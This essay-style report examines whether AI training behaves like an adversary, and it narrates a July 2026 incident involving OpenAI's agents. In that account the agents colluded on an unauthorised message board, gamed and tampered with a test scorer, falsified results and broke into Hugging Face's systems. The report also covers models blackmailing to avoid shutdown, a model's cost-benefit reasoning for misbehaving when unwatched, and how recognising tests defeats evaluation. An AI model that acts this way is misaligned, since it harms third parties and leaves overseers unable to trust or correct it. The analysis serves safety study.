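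Pope's main point was that the laws governing training are not adversaries. They do not "think back" or look for the weakest part of a developer's plan, so he thought intuitions from computer security would make alignment seem harder than it is. He also thought developers had made enormous progress against models that exploit loopholes in their instructions. In one study he cited, a language model first relied on shortcuts in its examples, but came to prefer genuine rules of language after more initial training on ordinary text. Such a model is more likely to learn what the developer meant from a limited number of examples.

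Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an intelligent adversary once it existed, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. He and his critics disagree about the training that comes before. The critics agree that training has no intent to deceive, but they point out that it searches for whatever scores well. If most scoring rules and sets of training data would lead to a misaligned model, developers need to look for weaknesses in their choice of both before training begins.

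*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to explain how training an AI can be dangerous without an enemy. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that a model cannot learn a certain kind of bad behaviour from its training. A more powerful learning system does no harm if the assumption is true, but is more likely to find the behaviour if it is false. In that case the developers would be safer with a weaker system, much as someone facing an opponent would be safer with a weaker opponent.

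In the essay's example, the biologist Michael Wade bred populations of beetles and repeatedly selected those with few adults. Some populations laid fewer eggs, as one might have hoped, but in others the beetles took longer to mature or ate more of the eggs and larvae. There were many ways to get the small populations Wade selected for, and the beetles evolved several of them without knowing his aim.

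A reader correctly pointed out that a false assumption can cause a disaster even if the system never discovers it, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. But this doesn't answer the essay's main point. A reactor under random conditions may run for years without reaching the dangerous state, but training that rewards such a state will move towards it, as the example of the best of ten million answers shows.

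Pope is right that training lacks the abilities that make an attacker so hard to beat. It cannot bluff, hide an exploit for later or learn about a test that nobody has used in training. But as his critics correctly point out, this doesn't make its failures random. In the earlier table's terms, training resembles blind evolution more than the Pentium or the SonicWall intruders. Developers should expect it to find any loophole that earns reward, but they don't need to expect it to prepare for their next repair.

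How much this matters depends on how often training reaches a loophole before the intended behaviour. Pope argues that large models generalise well, which is a reason to expect fewer bad outcomes, and the improvement on hidden tests in Chen and colleagues' study supports that argument. But reward hacking has persisted in models much more capable than those of 2023, so better generalisation has not removed the problem.

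### What evidence would separate the views

If repairs remove faults from a fixed stock, they should last, and each one should leave fewer failures for other testers to find. If training keeps selecting faults, results on the old tests will improve while failures appear elsewhere. Several experiments could distinguish between these two possibilities.

| Experiment | Result if the faults are fixed | Result if training selects them |
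|---|---|---|
| Give the repaired model long training on other tasks | The failure stays rare | The failure returns, perhaps in a new form |
| Write new tests after the repair | The model fails fewer of them than before | It fails about as many as before |
| Train for longer with the same scoring rule | The score and the real quality rise together | The score rises while the quality levels off or falls |
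| Close one loophole and repeat the training | Cheating stays rare | The model learns another cheat |

The new tests have to come from people who did not help with the repair. Suppose that one attempted repair in ten works, and that an ineffective one still passes the developer's test one time in five. Only 36% of the repairs that pass then work. If the developer also requires a second test, which ineffective repairs pass equally often but independently, the share rises to 74%. It stays at 36% if the second test passes the same ineffective repairs as the first.

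Chen and colleagues' hidden tests are a good start on the second experiment in the table, and the results favour Pope's view. Their study did not include the first experiment, which is probably the most important because developers often want to keep training a model after they repair it.

Evidence from released models is harder to interpret. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures, in which models acting autonomously sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These could be new forms of an old fault, or separate faults that earlier tests did not look for. To tell which, researchers would need to run the new scenarios on the older models and check whether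 training against blackmail made the other failures more or less common.

Anthropic also reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going outside the permitted targets. If later models pass these tests but break rules in other kinds of impossible task, that would support the selection view. If they respect the limits in tasks that look quite different, the repair has probably corrected the underlying fault, unless the models have learned to recognise tests.

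## AI misalignment when the model itself can plan

Unlike a chip or a bacterium, a language model might be able to tell a test from ordinary use, because its training text includes a lot about how people test language models. If it also had a reason to avoid correction, it could behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

### How a fault could become an opponent

Suppose training has left a model pursuing high ratings instead of useful answers. At first, this is an ordinary fault that testers can find and developers can train against. The model becomes an opponent only if it can do everything in the table below.

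| Step | Ability it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model pursues an unintended aim | Planning towards the same result in many situations | It has bad habits, which appear in tests |
| It understands that people may correct it | Knowledge of how developers test and retrain models | It misbehaves openly |
| It works out that correction would defeat its aim | Reasoning about what happens after the present task | It has no reason to hide anything |
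| It judges when people would notice | Recognising tests and monitoring | It has to behave well all the time or risk exposure |
| It acts on that judgement | Consistency over long periods, without revealing the plan in its written reasoning | It gives itself away |

Training may not weed out a model that seeks influence. Pace's *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who explains that such a model will also try to do well in training, because a good score is a way to gain influence. It may therefore score as well as a model with the intended aim. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce each kind.

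Whether a model with all these abilities misbehaves depends on what it would lose if someone noticed. Say that misbehaving unnoticed gains it 1 unit and that correction costs it 20. If p is the chance that someone is watching, misbehaving pays only when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 20

which means that p must be below about 5%. Occasional tests that look just like real use would restrain this model, although they would not repair it. A model that cares only about its present task has less to lose from later correction. If correction costs it 0.1 units, misbehaving pays unless p is above 91%.

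### Tests that a model can recognise

A model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", can make a good test result almost worthless. A model might misbehave one time in ten when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, the testers would see about 100 failures. If it recognised 99% of them, only ten tests could reveal the misbehaviour, and the testers would have a 35% chance of seeing no failures at all. At 99.9%, that chance rises to 90%.

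Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They then tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. The rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

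But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing them. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and that its absence made them more common. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. In an extreme case, a model could recognise 97% of the tests, avoid covert actions in those, and otherwise behave as before, and its rate of covert actions would still fall from 13% to 0.4%. The score alone cannot rule this out, though the study does not suggest anything so extreme.

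### Why the problem resembles computer security

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares designing a safe AI with designing a code that nobody can break. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up. A cryptographer has to find one that survives every attack an opponent could think of:

- Bridge: there is a design d that stands.
- Code: there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d survives a.

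The second task is harder, and so is knowing when you have succeeded, because a design that has survived every attack so far may fail against the next.

Arbital gives the example of a machine that asks for a password. Its builder proves mathematically that it answers only "Yep" or "Nope" and never accepts a wrong password, then locks it in a fortress. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the machine takes to answer. The program compares the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. If the password has 20 lower-case letters, there are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities. An attacker who times the replies can work it out letter by letter with at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses, although he may have to repeat each one many times.

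A system that searches hard for ways to achieve its aim could find gaps like this too. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, described an idealised agent called AIXI that does whatever will bring it the most reward. He imagined that its programmers would train it to do what they wanted by controlling the reward. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward signal away from the programmers. AIXI would still be working correctly, because it is defined only to maximise the signal, not to do what the programmers want.

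A reader of the article objected that it treats two problems as one. In the first, developers get exactly what they asked for and regret it, as with AIXI. In the second, they ask for one thing and get a system that plans towards something else. The reader thought the article gave good reasons for caution about the first, but found it much more speculative to assume that ordinary training might produce a malicious superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The reply was that this had already happened once, when natural selection favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who mostly pursue other things. The example shows that a search for one result can produce a planner with different aims, but not how often training on a computer will do so.

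Pace himself is concerned with what happens after such a planner appears. When ordinary software has a bug, it usually does something stupid or stops working. He compares a flawed AI to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers until it can bring itself down all at once, and then destroys all the other bridges.

He also doubts that seeing a little more of what a system does makes it much safer. If prison staff watch one office where prisoners work, the prisoners can dig their tunnel in another. In a prison with 20 offices, watching 19 instead of 10 raises the chance of spotting a tunnel in a random office from 50% to 95%, but the chance of spotting one dug by prisoners who know which offices are watched stays at zero. The extra watching may still get more useful work out of the prisoners. Similarly, seeing more of a model's reasoning, but not all of it, could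 make the model more useful without making it more secure.

A reply to Pace argued that developers could try to prevent a powerful opponent from arising. They would need a very reliable way to detect one as it forms, but nothing would yet be working to defeat the detector. The detector could still fail at random and let through an opponent, which would then resist correction. This seems a better description of training, but it is still demanding. If a detector misses one dangerous model in 100, and developers produce 100 such models over the years, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

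### Failures that cannot be retried

Most of the repairs in this report followed a failure that somebody survived. *A Cursed Problem*, chapter 10 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. According to Adler's review, the book argues that controlling such a system would be harder than the most difficult space missions. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a landing, but they have a precise science of spaceflight. Kraus (2025) objected in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the book's conclusion depends on questions nobody has settled.

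In May 2026 Yudkowsky developed the comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One of his examples is Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had planned for mistakes by making it possible to send new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake, and they never regained contact.

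Another example is Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and stopped transmitting in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience with earlier probes, knew the physics very well and could test equipment in a vacuum on the ground, but no test had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

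Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence poses a worse form of the same difficulty. People can survive a failed experiment on a weak AI because it can't kill them. The system that matters most will be able to, so it will differ from every system tested before it in at least one crucial way. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by first lending him ten dollars. A dishonest borrower would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

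He argues that if the decisive attempt goes badly wrong, nobody will be left to try again. He does not claim that experiments are useless. Mars Observer would have failed much sooner if NASA had learned nothing from earlier probes.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, replied that he accepts such attempts will happen but expects work with weaker AIs to reduce the danger substantially. People can, for instance, use those AIs for safety research and to strengthen the world's defences. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones. Historical examples can't settle this, especially since Yudkowsky chose projects that failed.

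Gradual progress helps only if the early steps would reveal the problem that matters later. Another participant pointed out that if you feared a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as powerful would not show whether the full-sized bomb was safe.

A third participant, who broadly agreed with Yudkowsky, thought an attempt could be more or less of a "first". Very realistic tests make the real event less of a first, and layers of monitoring make failure less likely to be fatal. But he expected several dangerous attempts, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. If two independent attempts each have a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 56%. He also noted that AI is worse than spaceflight in one respect, because an AI, unlike a rocket, may try to work out whether it is in a test.

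The number of attempts matters a lot. The table shows the chance of avoiding disaster on every attempt if the first has a 10% chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster on later attempts | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | Less than 0.01% |
| Falls to 10%/n on attempt n | 74% | 59% |
| Halves each time | 81% | 81% |

The middle row matches the k/t formula for software bugs. That rate of improvement is very useful when people can survive each failure. It isn't enough here, because the total risk keeps growing and the chance of survival slowly approaches zero. Marks expects only a limited number of dangerous rounds, after which people would either have suffered a catastrophe or handed the problem to AIs able to manage it. If he is right, early improvement matters more than what would happen after 100 attempts.

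Several readers noted that neither side can replay a war. Yudkowsky had also used the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to save France in 1940, but the German plan had only one chance too, and it worked. An AI that tried to seize power would face similar difficulties, since it could not rehearse the attempt under real conditions. The weaker side also has a better chance in a single round than in a longer contest. A side that wins 70% of single rounds would win 84% of best-of-five contests. Having only one round would therefore help people somewhat if they are the weaker side, but a participant doubted that defeating one attempt would prevent later ones, so people might have to win every round.

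Not every alignment failure leads to an attempt to seize power. If a model cheats on programming tests, its developers can usually correct it and carry on. The scope of Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends partly on how often misaligned models plan to resist their developers.

### What developers can do that police cannot

Pope denied that training is an adversary but accepted that a misaligned AI would be one once it existed. This leaves open how to tell whether a particular model has become an adversary.

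A plan alone does not show that a model has a lasting hostile aim. A chess program can set a trap ten moves ahead, yet it has no aim that continues after the game. A language model might deceive someone to finish a task and show no sign of the same purpose in its next conversation. To show a lasting aim, researchers would need to see the model pursue the same goal across unrelated tasks, preferably when doing so lowered its score on the task.

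Developers have better ways to look for misalignment than detectives have to investigate a criminal. They can read the model's written reasoning, examine its internal calculations, and put it back in exactly the same situation. If a model behaves suspiciously once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 repetitions should produce about ten examples to study. Misalignment found in one copy of a model is also evidence about every other copy, whereas catching one criminal may reveal little about others. Developers can then retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

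These advantages are large, but most depend on the model not recognising that it is being investigated. Its copies can also behave differently from one another, because each receives different instructions and information. Shared parameters may also make it easier for copies to cooperate, since each can expect the others to reason much as it does.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a target program and obtain a secret code as proof. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the start of METR's report.

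*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI supplied and which nearly all date from July 7 to 13. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. The agent that set up the board had decided it could not solve its own task legitimately. Within hours, more than 50 others had posted there, and together they had found a way to obtain the secret code for any task.

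The agents kept going because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify an agent that had clearly cheated. They spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some deliberately ended their own attempts so the others could learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their most common stated reason was to learn more about the scorer so they could trick it or tamper with it.

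These agents did most of what distinguishes an intelligent attacker from blind evolution. They studied a defence, prepared for a check they had not yet faced, and divided the work among themselves. Unlike a bacterium, they could change their methods within hours of learning something new.

The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test, which is much narrower than the motive of a spy or an enemy. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Agents had falsified the result in more than 7% of the records, but the examples the investigators saw were trials that anyone could easily notice. In one of the most serious cases, an agent proposed a harmful change to someone's code and described it misleadingly. At least one other agent judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part.

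Some of this behaviour fits the earlier calculation of what a model stands to lose. An agent that believed it had already disqualified itself had little reason to fear discovery, and one such agent was particularly interested in tampering with the records. The threat of later correction may do little to restrain a system that has nothing left to gain from behaving well.

It made little difference to Hugging Face, however, whether the agents that entered its systems hated the company or wanted a better test score. This is a problem for the argument that only a lasting hostile aim should worry us, because a sufficiently capable agent can do serious damage in pursuit of a short-term aim if people are in the way.

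The evidence on motive also has limits. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, and excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. It has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people relies heavily on their written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced them.

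The investigators also could not make full use of the advantages that developers are supposed to have. An internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not put the model back in the same situations to see what it would do, and had to rely on records of what had already happened.

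### When the opponent improves with the product

A planning AI is both the developer's product and the possible opponent. The abilities that let it manage a long research project would also help it to recognise a test, predict what its developers will do and keep to a plan. By contrast, when Intel designs a faster processor, the errors in the old one do not become harder to detect. A new antibiotic does not give bacteria the ability to plan, and a software patch may show an attacker where to look but does not make him more intelligent.

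Testers may therefore run more tests each year and still learn less. In the earlier example, the model recognised 99% of 1,000 tests, leaving ten useful ones. If the next model recognises 99.9% and the testers run 2,000 tests, only two are useful. Their chance of seeing no misbehaviour rises from 35% to 81%, even though the model misbehaves as often as before in real use. More realistic tests could help, but testers would have to keep improving them as the model improved.

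Developers also gain from more capable AI, because they can use it to check other AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI to read the records, because there were far too many for three people to read. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out roughly 5% of the activity. METR reported that one of these AI analysts failed to make clear that the misleading code change was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the analyst had done this on purpose, but even an unintentional bias would matter if people relied on such summaries to decide which cases to examine.

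Christiano, quoted by Pace, argues that efforts to suppress a system that seeks influence work only while the people or programs checking it understand more than it does. If AI does the checking, training may give the checker the same fault. The reply to Pace was more hopeful. If AI improves in small steps, people could use each generation to understand and correct the next, and might never face an opponent much more capable than they are with AI's help. This could work if each checker is trustworthy and able to understand its successor, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests that developers shouldn't assume either.

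Greater ability can also hide the danger for a while, because a more capable model misunderstands fewer instructions and makes fewer careless errors. Arbital calls one form of this the "valley of dangerous complacency" and gives the example of a robotic car that steers almost perfectly but occasionally drives off a cliff. People stop watching the road because they so rarely have to intervene. They might likewise stop watching a planning model closely just as it becomes able to choose when to misbehave.

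Arbital concludes that developers should avoid a contest with a superior opponent. Locked rooms and monitoring are worth having as a backup, but the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to harm people or evade their controls. Developers have the best chance of building one while they can still recognise and correct the model's mistakes.
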